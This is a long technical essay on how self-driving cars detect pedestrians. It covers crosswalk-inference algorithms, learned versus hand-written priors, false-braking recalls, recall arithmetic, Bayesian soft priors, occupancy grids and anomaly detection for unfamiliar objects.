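It rests on the idea that each person at an intersection is using some crosswalk, but the software doesn't know which one. If it knew where the crosswalks were, it could assign people to them. If it knew the assignments, it could work out where the crosswalks were. The expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard statistical method for problems with a hidden variable, starts with a guess and alternates between the two steps:

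1. It groups the positions into as many clusters as the intersection has corners, usually four. This works because people spend more time waiting at a corner than at any one point in the road. Lines between the corners give a first guess at the crosswalks.
2. It assigns each position to the nearest line, and drops positions more than 3.5 metres from every line.
3. It fits a new line through the positions assigned to each crosswalk. The points where these lines meet become the new corners.
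4. It repeats the second and third steps, gradually narrowing the band of positions it accepts, until the corners move by less than 5 centimetres in total.

For a line *ax + by + c* = 0, the distance in the second step is |*ax + by + c*| / √(*a*² + *b*²). Someone who stands outside a shop for ten minutes produces hundreds of detections, which pull a corner towards that person. To limit this, the early rounds record only whether anyone has ever occupied each 10-centimetre square, so the person outside the shop counts about as much as someone passing through.

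Greer and Trivedi tried the method at three sites. At an intersection in Chattanooga, Tennessee, they ran it on three separate batches of lidar data. The corners estimated from each batch were on average 0.67 metres from those estimated from all three combined. This tests consistency more than accuracy, because the combined estimate comes from the same data rather than a survey of the street. At a traffic circle at Stanford University with no marked crosswalks, the method identified the routes people used most. At a painted crosswalk in La Jolla, California, the results showed that people cut across diagonally instead of following the markings.

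The La Jolla result is the most informative of the three because people there had a marked crosswalk and still walked somewhere else. A map of the routes people actually walked would give a prediction program a better starting probability than the paint would.

But the method also simplifies what people do. Someone has to set the number of corners and the width of each crosswalk, and the method does worse where people gather away from the corners. It assumes that most people cross in straight lines between corners, and it discards the rest as outliers, including people who cross in the middle of the block. Greer and Trivedi then classify people with simple rules, which label someone as jaywalking if they cross from sidewalk to sidewalk while avoiding the corners. That label might help to predict a person's path, but it would be a bad reason to ignore them.

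The software must detect people where its map shows no crosswalk before it can learn that an unmarked one is there. A car that searched for pedestrians only at known crosswalks would never collect evidence that its map was incomplete.

### The argument from messiness

All this seems to support the broader conclusion that engineers should stop writing assumptions about the world into software and let it learn from data. The argument has three premises, some stronger than others.

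The first is that unusual situations are too numerous to list. Sutton (2019), a researcher known for his work on reinforcement learning, makes a general version of this claim in *The Bitter Lesson*. He writes that the complexity of things like space, objects and multiple agents is "endless", and that researchers should build in methods for discovering it instead of their own discoveries. He does not discuss driving, but streets offer many examples. A tow truck driver works on the shoulder of a freeway. Passengers walk from a station by the shortest route. According to Carrier Management's article, some people step in front of driverless cars on purpose, back away and step out again to see what happens. An engineer could write a rule for each of these, but the next case would be different.

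The second premise is that rules interact. With 10 rules there are 45 pairs that might conflict, and with 50 there are 1,225, before counting combinations of three or more. Suppose one rule says that people cross only at mapped crosswalks, and another says that people behind a fence will not enter the road. Both usually work. Then a construction crew fences off a crosswalk and leaves a gap in the fence further along. The first rule still predicts a crossing at the blocked crosswalk, and neither rule predicts one at the gap. In the Tempe crash, the software discarded an object's history each time it changed the object's label, which did more damage because the software also used the label to choose the object's goal.

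This premise is easy to overstate, though, because most pairs of rules never affect the same decision, and engineers can limit conflicts by giving a small set of rules priority. Learned models have interactions too, and these are harder to inspect because they are spread over millions or billions of numerical weights.

The third premise is that learning from data improves further than hand-written knowledge does, which Sutton supports with examples from history. In chess, massive search outperformed programs built on human understanding of the game and beat the world champion in 1997. About 20 years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes. Sutton concludes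 that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but progress then levels off, and methods that can use more computation eventually outperform it.

That history is impressive, but driving is harder to practise than chess or Go. A chess program has the exact rules, can play millions of games against itself, and does no harm when it loses. Driving software can practise in simulation, but somebody has to build the simulated pedestrians without knowing exactly how real ones will behave. Sutton's claim is also about the long run, and he accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. A company putting cars on the road this year needs methods that work with this year's data and computers. His argument gives a good reason to expect hand-written crosswalk knowledge to matter less over time, but a much weaker reason to remove all of it now.

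### Human choices in learned models

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that learning moves human knowledge elsewhere rather than removing it from a system. People still design the network, decide how to train it, and collect and label the examples. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to count only the knowledge that engineers no longer write as rules and leave out this other work.

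His first example is convolutional neural networks, which drove the progress in image recognition that Sutton cites. These networks apply the same filters across the whole picture. Their designers built in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the frame, because making a network learn this would multiply the cost of training. This hand-made assumption is almost the reverse of a crosswalk-only search, since it has the software look for the same shapes everywhere. So building in an assumption by hand doesn't necessarily make the software narrower.

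Brooks also describes a network trained for autonomous driving that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A human driver would know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network had no built-in way to recover a sign's true colour under different lighting, and it had not learned to do so from tens of millions of training images. It might learn from better images and labels, but people would then have to collect those instead of building in the ability.

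The Washington counts show how much such work can matter. If a company recorded 1,000 crossings to train a model, about 30 would be outside a crosswalk on the block where people kept to the crosswalks most, compared with about 366 on the block with the grassy median. The choice of street changes the number of mid-block examples twelvefold, even though nobody has written a rule about crosswalks. Experiments are needed to show whether models trained on lopsided recordings come to depend on crosswalks.

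Rare events are also a problem for systems that learn from examples. If a situation arises once in 100,000 crossings, a dataset of 70,000 crossings has about an even chance of containing no example of it. A model trained on data without that example has a gap similar to that of a system whose engineer forgot to write a rule. More data helps with each particular rarity, but if unusual situations really are endless, any dataset will miss some. The first premise of the messiness argument is therefore also a reason to doubt that learning from examples alone will be enough.

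A model trained on people in many settings may recognise someone in a setting that was not in its training data, because a person on a median looks much like a person on a sidewalk. This can fail, as it did with the stop sign. But a fixed rule that skips the median will miss every pedestrian there, however well the model recognises people.

Brooks wants each approach judged by everything it requires, including electricity. He wrote in 2019 that self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computation, compared with 20 watts for a human brain. By that standard, a simple piece of built-in knowledge may be worth keeping if it saves a lot of computation. Searching only at crosswalks does save some, because the software processes a smaller area. But it also means not looking in places where people die, and that risk belongs in the comparison too.

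### Could people change instead?

Another option is to make streets less messy for the software. In 2018, a few months after the Tempe crash, some supporters of driverless cars suggested that pedestrians should behave more predictably. The best known was Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher whose venture fund had invested in the self-driving company Drive.AI. "What we tell people is, 'Please be lawful and please be considerate,'" he said in Carrier Management's article. Supporters reasoned that software is more likely to identify people who use crosswalks, where markings and signals provide extra clues.

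Ng pointed out that people have adapted to new kinds of transport before. They learned not to stand on railway tracks, and that school buses stop often and children may dart out in front of them. In the 1920s, American cities made room for cars by changing how people used the street. Maya Pindeus, whose company models pedestrian behaviour for makers of self-driving cars, compared such education with campaigns in Germany and Austria that followed a spate of jaywalking deaths. Pedestrian deaths in Germany fell from more than 6,000 in 1970 to fewer than 500 in 2016. It is hard to say how much the campaigns contributed, since cars, roads and emergency medicine also changed over that period.

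Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, replied that Ng was "just redefining the goalposts to make the job easier". If driverless cars are safe only when kept apart from pedestrians and human drivers, he said, we already have that technology in trains. Brooks objected that the promise had been to eliminate traffic deaths, and that it now seemed to depend on training all humans to behave differently. Uber and Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless taxis, said they aimed to handle the world as it is.

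Ng's school bus example works against the proposal. The children still dart into the road, so drivers have learned to slow down. That is a reason for driving software to be cautious where children are likely, not to expect them to stay on the pavement.

Crosswalk-only software would miss some pedestrians even if everyone obeyed the law. A person crossing mid-block in Arizona or at an unpainted corner in California may be crossing legally, and so may almost anyone crossing an ordinary street in Britain. The software would work only if everyone crossed on paint it could find. Some people have little choice about where they are in the road, such as a driver whose car has broken down or a small child.

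Education can still reduce dangerous encounters, and people may well learn how driverless cars behave, as they did with buses. The company can treat that as a bonus, as long as the software's safety doesn't depend on it.

### Which assumptions survive

A reader commenting under Brooks's post suggested that knowledge built into a system should rule out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones. This is a useful test, and some assumptions about pedestrians pass it easily. A person on foot takes up space, cannot vanish between two sensor readings, and does not move faster than 13 metres per second, which is quicker than the fastest sprinters. These assumptions hold even on messy streets, whether the pedestrian is a jaywalker, a tow truck driver or a child chasing a ball, and a designer gains little by making a network learn them from scratch.

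The assumption that people cross only at crosswalks is wrong too often to be built into driving software. Software that looked for pedestrians only at crosswalks would miss roughly one crossing in ten even on blocks with good crosswalks, and probably most fatal crossings. Adding exceptions for medians, bus stops or broken-down cars would recover some of these, but the software would still miss people in situations the designers had not thought of.

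Errors in a soft prior are easier to correct with further evidence. In the earlier example, 2 in 100 people standing at a kerb were about to cross, and a step into the road raised the probability to 80%. Suppose the designers had set the starting probability ten times too low, at 0.2%. The same step would raise it only to about 29%. But if a second, independent cue, such as another step, is 20 times as likely from someone who is crossing, the probability rises to 89%. The software therefore needs one more cue to make up for the mistaken prior. If that cue takes half a second to arrive, a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in the meantime. That distance can determine whether the car stops in time or hits someone, so designers still need to set the prior carefully.

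Cautionary rules also withstand the messiness argument, because an incomplete list of places to slow down does not make other places more dangerous, as long as the software looks for people across the whole street. The argument is therefore strongest against exemptions, whether an engineer wrote them or a network learned them. A model that effectively gives mid-block crossings no chance has the same fault as the two-line rule, and is harder to correct because engineers cannot fix it by deleting a line of code.

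## Why do engineers add a crosswalk condition, and what does it cost?

Limiting the search for pedestrians to the area around crosswalks gives the software less of the scene to process and reduces false alarms. The car brakes less often for people who were never going to cross, and anyone on the team can read the rule. Early pedestrian-detection systems also limited the search, though the ones described here didn't use crosswalks to do it.

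### Less to compute

Engineers of early systems had little choice but to limit the search, because computers were slow. One way to find people in a camera image is a sliding window, where the program cuts out a rectangle, runs a classifier on it, and repeats this at every position and size. Gavrila and Munder (2007), in *Multi-cue Pedestrian Detection and Tracking from a Moving Vehicle*, judged this too slow for real-time use with the powerful classifiers of the day. Their overview of existing systems includes one from 2000 that needed 20 minutes on a 200 MHz computer. A stripped-down version ran at ten images a second and still found 70% of pedestrians, but its false alarms rose from 0.15 to 3 per image.

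Gavrila and Munder's system, PROTECTOR, narrowed the search in stages. It used depth measurements from a pair of cameras to pick out regions where a pedestrian might be. It then compared the outlines in those regions with several thousand pedestrian silhouettes, arranged in a tree so that one poor match could rule out a whole branch. A neural network examined the texture of the remaining regions, and a final check used denser depth data. The system processed 3 to 7 images a second and found 61% to 81% of pedestrians in each image. A faster setting doubled the speed and found 59% to 75%. *Detecting Pedestrians with Stereo Vision*, by Howard, Matthies and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes a system that also used two cameras to pick out promising regions quickly before classifying them by shape.

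Limiting where software searches can greatly reduce how much of an image it has to process. *LiDAR-assisted Large-scale Privacy Protection in Street-view Cycloramas* (2019) describes software that finds faces and number plates in street panoramas. Its designers expected these to be at most two metres above the ground, so the software locates the ground by laser and searches only a band around it, on average 31% of each panorama.

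These programs assumed that people take up space and stand on the ground, which is true almost everywhere. Even so, the survey *Multiple Human Tracking in RGB-D Data* (2016) points out that methods that select regions using a flat ground plane cannot handle uneven ground. A crosswalk condition can shrink the search area much further, but it assumes that pedestrians appear only at crosswalks, which is wrong far more often.

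Checking only part of the street also saves less computation than it used to. Many modern detection networks compute features for the whole scene in one pass, as Apollo's does by default, so discarding part of the result afterwards saves little. A cheap processor in an ordinary car may benefit more, but saving computation is now a weak reason on its own to skip most of the street.

### Fewer false alarms

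The better reason for a crosswalk condition is that detectors raise false alarms. Suppose a detector raises 10 false alarms on a long drive, spread evenly along the road, and 5% of the road's length is near a crosswalk. If the software ignores detections everywhere else, 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 false alarms remain. Few changes to a detector could remove 95% of its false alarms so easily.

The gain depends on where the false alarms occur. *Semantic Driven Multi-Camera Pedestrian Detection* (2018) describes a filter that discards detections outside the areas where people could walk. The filter tended to raise precision, the share of reported pedestrians who were real, but it made no difference in scenes where the ground filled most of the view, because no false detections fell outside those areas. Crosswalks are often at busy corners with signposts and traffic lights, which a detector may mistake for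 people. If half of the 10 false alarms come from such corners, the crosswalk condition leaves 5 of them rather than 0.5.

False alarms can also injure people. In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles in the United States, mostly Tucson SUVs, because their emergency braking could engage earlier than drivers expected. Hyundai's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), attributes this to camera software that was "conservatively tuned" to detect imminent frontal crashes. The company had received 376 reports over 18 months. In four of them, a vehicle following closely had hit the Hyundai from behind, allegedly injuring four people. Transport Canada, which published a recall for the same fault, warned that sudden braking when there is no risk of a collision could increase the risk of a crash.

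The filing mentions the distance to surrounding vehicles but not pedestrians, so a crosswalk condition would not have been the obvious remedy. Hyundai instead retuned the software to brake closer to when drivers expected. Engineers can often reduce false alarms by correcting the part that causes them, without exempting most of the road from pedestrian detection.

Heavy trucks have had similar problems. According to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, Paccar recalled more than 6,000 trucks in 2026 because their radar software could revert to a default setting and place objects from the left lane in the truck's path. Nobody had reported an injury. In 2023, NHTSA began investigating false braking in two other makes of truck, after reports that included 24 crashes, 13 alleged injuries and one death. The reports don't establish how many of the crashes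 the braking caused.

Regulators have to weigh false braking against missed collisions. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to give major carmakers until September 2031 to meet a new braking standard. In the agency's preliminary tests, current systems had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking and its dangers. Uber was also worried about false alarms when it added its one-second delay before emergency braking.

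### Smoother driving and readable code

A car can also respond to real people too often. In the earlier example, 2 in 100 people standing at a kerb with no crosswalk were about to cross. A car that slowed for all 100 would slow needlessly 98 times. Passengers would find this tiresome, and drivers behind might start overtaking in risky places. Adding a condition to the prediction step, so that it forecasts a crossing only near a crosswalk, prevents most of this slowing.

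A written condition is also easy to trace. The NTSB could explain many of the Tempe car's forecasts because Uber's engineers had specified which goals went with which labels. Testers can check a rule with a 20-metre limit by placing a dummy 19 metres from a crosswalk and then 21 metres away, a more direct check than a learned network allows. But the software would ignore the dummy at 21 metres, and it would ignore a real pedestrian there too, even though engineers could find the line of code responsible.

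### How many people does it miss?

A detector that searches for people only where it has found a crosswalk has a recall of *q* × *c* × *r*, where *q* is the share of dangerous encounters that happen at crosswalks, *c* is the share of those crosswalks that the software finds, and *r* is the share of people it finds when it looks. The shares multiply because all three conditions must hold for the software to find someone. With illustrative values of 0.25, 0.9 and 0.95, recall is about 0.21.

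```
recall with the condition      q × c × r = 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.21
recall without the condition   r                             = 0.95
```

Of 1,000 dangerous encounters, 250 happen at crosswalks. The software finds the crosswalk in 225 of these and the person in about 214. It misses the other 786, compared with 50 if it had searched everywhere. (The formula ignores the occasional lucky mistake, when the software takes a shadow for a crosswalk and happens to search in the right place.)

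Better detectors would barely raise recall, because it cannot exceed *q*. Even with *c* and *r* both perfect, recall would be only 0.25. With imperfect detectors and *q* at 0.86, the average for ordinary crossings on the Washington blocks, recall would be about 0.74, and *q* may be much lower for dangerous encounters.

Measuring only precision can hide this loss. Suppose that, without the condition, the software raises 10 false alarms for every dangerous encounter in a test drive. It then reports 0.95 real people on average for every 10 false alarms, a precision of about 9%. With the condition, it reports 0.21 real people for every 0.5 false alarms, a precision of about 30%. A team that tracked only precision would conclude that the condition had made its detector more than three times as good.

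*Seek and You Will Find* (2019) describes a pedestrian detector with a similar two-step structure. The detector first selects zones of the image that may contain people, then searches for people inside them. According to the paper, errors in the first step can strongly affect the final result.

The three quantities are also not independent, because darkness and rain make both people and painted stripes harder to see. If *c* falls to 0.6 and *r* to 0.7 on a wet night while *q* stays the same, recall falls by about a quarter without the condition, from 0.95 to 0.7, and by half with it, from 0.21 to 0.105.

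An engineer who multiplied averages would miss this pattern. If half of the encounters happen on wet nights, the average values of *c* and *r* are 0.75 and 0.825, and the formula gives 0.155. The true average is slightly higher, at 0.159, because the software sometimes misses both the person and the crosswalk in the same encounter, which counts as only one failure. The overall figure therefore looks fine, even though the software performs worst at night, when most pedestrian deaths occur. Engineers can avoid this problem by measuring each step under the same conditions and counting only the cases that reached it.

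Designers of staged detectors knew about this problem early on. Gavrila and Munder cite a rule for tuning such systems that holds only if the stages are statistically independent. For PROTECTOR, they instead tuned the stages in sequence, measuring how each new stage performed together with those before it.

### A single point of failure

The crosswalk detector becomes a single point of failure, a part whose breakdown disables the whole system. If *c* is zero, *q* × *c* × *r* is also zero, however good the pedestrian detector is. Worn paint or an outdated map can reduce *c* to zero at one crossing, and a software fault can do so at every crossing.

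Adding a second pedestrian detector doesn't solve the problem, because both detectors still run only where the software finds a crosswalk. If each detector finds 95% of people and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1 person in 400. But with the crosswalk condition, the second detector raises recall only from 0.214 to 0.224.

Someone could also cause the failure on purpose. An attacker has to interfere with the car or with how people look to hide them from an ordinary detector. With a crosswalk-only detector, an attacker may be able to hide everyone who crosses at a location just by covering the stripes or deleting the crossing from the map. The failure is hard to notice while driving because the software produces the same empty list of pedestrians for a street it has not searched as for a street with nobody in it.

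### What a soft prior does instead

Engineers can keep much of the benefit by letting the crosswalk change how much evidence the software needs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 1 in 100 means odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely the evidence is if a person is present than if nobody is.

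```
updated odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

near a crosswalk    1/99 × 5,000     ≈ 50.5    probability ≈ 0.98
elsewhere           1/9,999 × 5,000  ≈ 0.50    probability ≈ 0.33
```

In this example, a person is in the car's path in 1 in 100 cases near a crosswalk and 1 in 10,000 elsewhere, and the camera image is 5,000 times more likely if someone is there than if no one is. From the same image, the software calculates that a person is almost certainly there if the car is near a crosswalk, but gets a doubtful result elsewhere. One more cue could resolve that doubt, as it did for the person at the kerb.

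A hard condition sets the starting odds of a pedestrian away from a crosswalk to zero, and no later evidence can raise them. This breaks what the statistician Dennis Lindley called "Cromwell's rule", which reserves probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 for statements that logic alone settles. The name comes from a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

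### Scene context in computer vision

Soft priors of this kind came from research on how an object's surroundings help identify it. Early systems used hand-written rules. VISIONS (1978) had separate programs for different kinds of objects and checked their guesses against each other with if-then rules. CONDOR (1991) used a large collection of rules to decide which method to apply where. *Contextual Priming for Object Detection* (Torralba and Sinha, 2001) replaced such rules with probabilities learned from 2,400 labelled pictures.

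Their program summarises the whole picture in a few dozen numbers that describe its dominant patterns, such as the lines of buildings along a street. From these it estimates whether the picture contains people, and likely positions and sizes for them, before it searches for anyone. The underlying formula is Bayes' rule with the scene added:

```
P(person | patch, scene) = P(patch | person, scene) / P(patch | scene) × P(person | scene)
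```

The "patch" is the small part of the image that might show a person. The last factor is the soft prior, and the fraction before it measures how well the patch fits a person in that scene.

Torralba and Sinha also tested how well the scene alone predicts what is in a picture. Their program judged whether each picture contained people, furniture, vehicles or vegetation, and was right 82% of the time on average, or 95% when it judged only the half it was most confident about. They suggest that the program can reliably rule out an object without searching for it when the scene makes it unlikely enough, which turns the soft prior back into a hard condition. An error rate of 1 in 20 may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but a car would need a far lower one before it skipped the search.

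People use context in much the same way. Torralba and Sinha show a blurred street scene in which viewers see a car and a pedestrian, but the "pedestrian" is the same car shape turned on its end. When the picture is sharp, viewers recognise the rotated car because the details outweigh what they expect to see in a street.

Hoiem, Efros and Hebert (2008), in *Putting Objects in Perspective*, used the three-dimensional layout of a scene. From a single photograph, their program estimates which surfaces are ground, upright or sky, along with the height of the horizon and of the camera. It then checks whether each possible pedestrian is a plausible size:

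```
real height ≈ camera height × height in image / distance of feet below horizon in image
```

The program combines this context with an ordinary detector's score, using the same odds calculation in logarithms. The test used 422 outdoor images containing 720 pedestrians. At one false alarm per image, one of the best pedestrian detectors of the time found 57% of the pedestrians by itself and 66% with the added context. So at a fixed number of false alarms, a soft prior can raise recall, whereas a crosswalk-only search lowers it.

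The prior also caused errors. The program sometimes reported pedestrians in places where they could have been but were not. It also missed a man standing on a step, apparently because the step made his estimated height too great. With a camera at 1.67 metres, the height formula gives 1.93 metres for a person 1.7 metres tall on a 20-centimetre step, because their raised feet make them seem further away. Under the program's assumed spread of adult heights, that is about 40 times less likely than average height. On two such steps, the estimate is 2.24 metres, which is roughly 400 million times less likely than average height. A prior that never reaches zero can therefore still act like a hard condition if it falls steeply enough. Hoiem and colleagues suggest letting objects usually rest on the same ground but appear anywhere "with non-zero probability", which applies Cromwell's rule.

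When the researchers estimated the prior from how common each type of surface was in their training pictures, the program relied too heavily on geometry, possibly because those pictures showed general outdoor scenes while the test pictures showed Boston streets. They gave every type equal weight instead. A crosswalk prior measured in one city could mislead a car in another for the same reason.

Neural networks trained on large collections of labelled images have since replaced most of these separate context models. They take in a wide area around each possible pedestrian and can learn from examples how people relate to their surroundings, without anyone programming those relationships. Hoiem and colleagues' design let engineers add a new type of object without retraining everything, which the team considered an advantage. Engineers mostly gave that up in exchange for better detection. They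 also lost the explicit starting probability for a person in the middle of a block, which they could look up in the older models and raise if it was too low.

### When is it worth braking?

Whether a probability of 0.33 justifies an emergency stop depends on how much harm each mistake does. Let *p* be the probability that a person is in the car's path, *F* the harm from a false stop and *H* the harm from hitting someone. Assume that if a person is there, braking prevents the collision and does no harm of its own.

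```
expected cost of braking       (1 − p) × F
expected cost of driving on    p × H
brake if                       p × H > (1 − p) × F,  so  p > F / (F + H)
```

If hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as a false stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. It should therefore brake at both 0.98 and 0.33. A designer could justify driving on at 0.33 only by believing that hitting a person is less than twice as bad as a false stop.

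In the earlier figures, a hard condition removes 95% of false alarms but makes the system miss an extra 0.74 people per dangerous encounter. If *H* is 1,000*F* and the car brakes for every alarm, the condition reduces the total harm from missed people and false alarms only if there are more than about 775 false alarms for each dangerous encounter.

Early detectors could easily exceed that. PROTECTOR tracked 0.3 to 3.5 false pedestrians a minute in its more accurate setting. Even at 0.3, a car driven for an hour a day would produce more than 6,000 false alarms a year, while its driver might go years without coming close to hitting someone. Engineers at the time had good reason to filter heavily. But when a detector is wrong this often, the software should filter by requiring stronger evidence before it brakes. If the chance that a person is present starts at 1 in 10,000, evidence has to be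 only about 10 times more likely with a person there than without one to raise that chance past the 0.1% threshold. The software can remove many false alarms by ignoring weaker signs away from crosswalks and still brake for someone it sees clearly.

Among other things, this model ignores that a false stop is more dangerous on a motorway with a truck close behind than on an empty street, and that braking late may reduce the impact without preventing it. It also requires the detector's scores to be realistic probabilities, which they often aren't without correction.

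Repeated images are a bigger problem because they may not be independent evidence. Suppose ten images in a row each provide evidence that is 5 times as likely if a person is present as if no one is. If the images are independent, the combined ratio is 5 to the tenth power, or nearly 10 million, and the probability of a person away from a crosswalk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 99.9%. But if all ten show the same person-shaped shadow, the later ones add almost nothing, so the ratio stays near 5 and the probability near 0.05%, below the braking threshold. In one of Hoiem and colleagues' pictures, a row of similar windows produced repeated false detections. The program counted them as separate evidence, which threw off its estimate of the horizon, and it missed a real car.

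The model also allows only two actions, braking or driving on. Near a crosswalk, the starting probability of 1% is already above the 0.1% threshold, so a car that followed the formula literally would stop at every crosswalk before its camera had checked whether anyone was there. A real car can slow down gently and look again. This is far less disruptive than an emergency stop, so the car can do it on much weaker evidence.

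## How does perception work when it is not given a list of special cases?

A car can slow down for a second look only if its software has registered that something is there. Suppose a person pushes a shopping cart, piled high with flattened cardboard, across a two-lane street with no crossing nearby. From an approaching car, the person and the cart form a single outline about two metres wide, and the cardboard hides part of the person's body. A pedestrian detector may give this outline a low score, and an engineer is unlikely to have written a rule for it. The simplest way to make the car respond anyway is to have the software detect objects without identifying them.

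### Measuring which parts of the road are occupied

The software divides the road and its surroundings into an occupancy grid, with cells perhaps 20 centimetres wide, and estimates whether each cell contains anything solid. *OA-MPPI* (2026), which describes a navigation system for drones, sets out the usual method for lidar. When a laser pulse comes back, the cell that reflected it probably contains something, and the cells it passed through are probably empty. Cells that no pulse has reached, such as those behind a parked van, stay "unknown".

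The software stores the odds for each cell as a logarithm, so that it can combine evidence by adding. Suppose a return is four times as likely from an occupied cell as from an empty one:

```
                       odds of being occupied    probability
before any pulse       1 to 1                    50%
after one return       4 to 1                    80%
after three returns    64 to 1                   98%
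```

Pulses that later pass through the same cell lower the odds that it is occupied, so the cell clears once the cart has moved on. If the lidar sends out pulses 0.2 degrees apart, they are about 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres, and each square metre of cardboard returns about 33 of them. At 100 metres it returns about 8.

The software measures motion by comparing successive grids. The person walks at 1.2 metres per second and covers only 12 centimetres in a tenth of a second, which is less than one cell. After half a second, the occupied cells have shifted by three. A car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in that half second, so if it was 50 metres away, it still has 43 metres and needs 19 metres to stop.

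The planner can now project the occupied cells forward at their measured speed and check whether they will overlap with the car's path. The drone system in *OA-MPPI* enlarges every obstacle by the drone's radius so that the planner can treat the drone as a point. *Inverse RL Scene Dynamics Learning for Nonlinear Predictive Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a car whose grid combines lidar and radar and whose planner treats only free space as drivable. None of these steps requires identifying the cart. Uber's software in Tempe discarded Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it changed her label, and a grid without labels can't lose positions this way.

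The grid also registers things that a car should ignore. A drifting plastic bag or a cloud of exhaust can reflect laser pulses and cause the car to brake hard unnecessarily. The road surface reflects pulses too, so the software has to separate it from the objects standing on it. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods for removing the ground are sensitive to their settings and miss many smaller objects. A loaded cart rises well above the road surface, but a person who has fallen next to it may lie low enough to be removed along with the ground.

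While the person waits at the kerb with the cart, the grid gives no more warning of a crossing than Autoware's straight-line forecast does.

A grid covering 100 by 100 metres has 250,000 cells. Adding 20 layers of height makes 5 million, which the software has to update several times a second. *LEGO-Motion* (2025) describes predicting motion in full three-dimensional grids as too slow for driving. It instead uses a flat grid viewed from above, in which a network estimates a velocity for every cell. Such grids suit irregular shapes like the cart, but the predictions may not make physical sense, for example if the front of the cart is predicted to move faster than the back. *LEGO-Motion* therefore adds information about whole objects.

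### When the grid comes from cameras

Lidar measures distance directly, but a system that uses only cameras has to estimate it from images. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* contrasts Waymo's cars, which build a detailed three-dimensional model from several kinds of sensor, with Tesla's Cybercab, which has eight cameras and no lidar or radar. A camera-only system can still produce an occupancy grid, but it relies on a neural network trained on examples to estimate which cells are occupied. The training data therefore limit what the system can detect, even when it doesn't have to classify objects.

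Many of these networks also assign each cell a class, such as "road" or "vehicle". Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, warn that existing methods concentrate on scenes like those in their training data and can miss or misinterpret unfamiliar objects. They built a system to flag such objects. Within a radius of 1.2 metres, it scored 65.5% on AuROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar cell gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%. The task is new and the method may improve, but for now an open-ended camera grid can easily overlook the unfamiliar objects it is meant to detect.

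### Matching images with words

Naming objects would help the software ignore the plastic bag and allow for the possibility that the person with the cart will stop or turn back. An open-vocabulary detector can use names that were not among the labels in its training images. Developers usually begin by training two networks together on captioned pictures. One network turns a picture into a long list of numbers, and the other does the same with text. Training adjusts both until a picture and its own caption produce similar lists.

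In the car, the software compares each part of the camera image with a set of names. It treats the lists of numbers as vectors, takes the cosine of the angle between them as the similarity, and turns the similarities into shares that add up to 100%. In this invented example, the correct description is missing at first:

```
share = exp(100 × similarity) / sum of exp(100 × similarity) over all names

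name                     similarity    share at first    share with all four names
motorcycle               0.27          88%               1.8%
pedestrian               0.25          12%               0.2%
car                      0.20          0.1%              0.0%
person pushing a cart    0.31          –                 98%
```

With the first three names, the software reports a motorcycle with 88% confidence, because the shares must add up to 100% even if none of the names fits. Adding a fourth name corrects the mistake without new training. But someone had to think of that name, so some of the special cases are now listed in the vocabulary instead of the code.

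*OV3D-Bench* (2026) tested seven open-vocabulary detectors that locate objects in three dimensions from a single camera image. The detectors failed mainly at naming objects and were better at locating them. Such a detector is therefore more likely to mislabel an object than to miss it. This does little harm if the planner brakes for any detected object in the car's path. But if a later filter discards objects with certain labels, as Autoware's can for "unknown" objects outside the mapped lanes, a wrong label can remove a person from the data.

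### Scoring what does not fit

Anomaly detection skips the name and asks how unlike the training data something is. *ReinSeg* (2026) lists several ways to score this. The most obvious uses the network's confidence: if its best guess gets a share of only 40%, the object may be unfamiliar. This fails when the network is confidently wrong, which can happen because the shares depend only on the differences between the raw scores. An energy score also takes their overall size into account:

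```
energy = −ln(sum of exp(raw score) over all classes)

                  car    pedestrian    pole    best share    energy
ordinary car       8         2           1       99.7%        −8.0
loaded cart        2        −4          −5       99.7%        −2.0
```

The network gives both objects the same confidence score for "car." The cart's energy is higher because none of the known classes fits it well, so a threshold between the two energies would flag the cart.

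Another approach, outlier exposure, trains the network on examples of odd objects so that it learns to give them low confidence. Developers can also measure how far an object lies from every known class in the network's internal representation. The method in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) does this and, according to *ReinSeg*, needs no real anomalies for training.

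All these scores are relative to a particular set of training data. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) distinguishes new objects from changed conditions, such as a familiar street in heavy fog. Its detectors for changed conditions scored above 99% AuROC in almost every test. Knowing that the whole image is unusual can justify driving more slowly, but it does not show where the cart is.

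Nekrasov and colleagues built the STU benchmark to test whether lidar software can locate unfamiliar objects. They recorded 70 sequences with such objects on the road. For the 68 staged sequences, they put things like a chair, a surfboard or a computer monitor on a quiet road and drove past in a car with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras. Most of the objects were less than a metre tall and returned fewer than 50 laser points on average. The benchmark leaves out the hardest cases, because it counts only objects within 50 metres that return more than five points.

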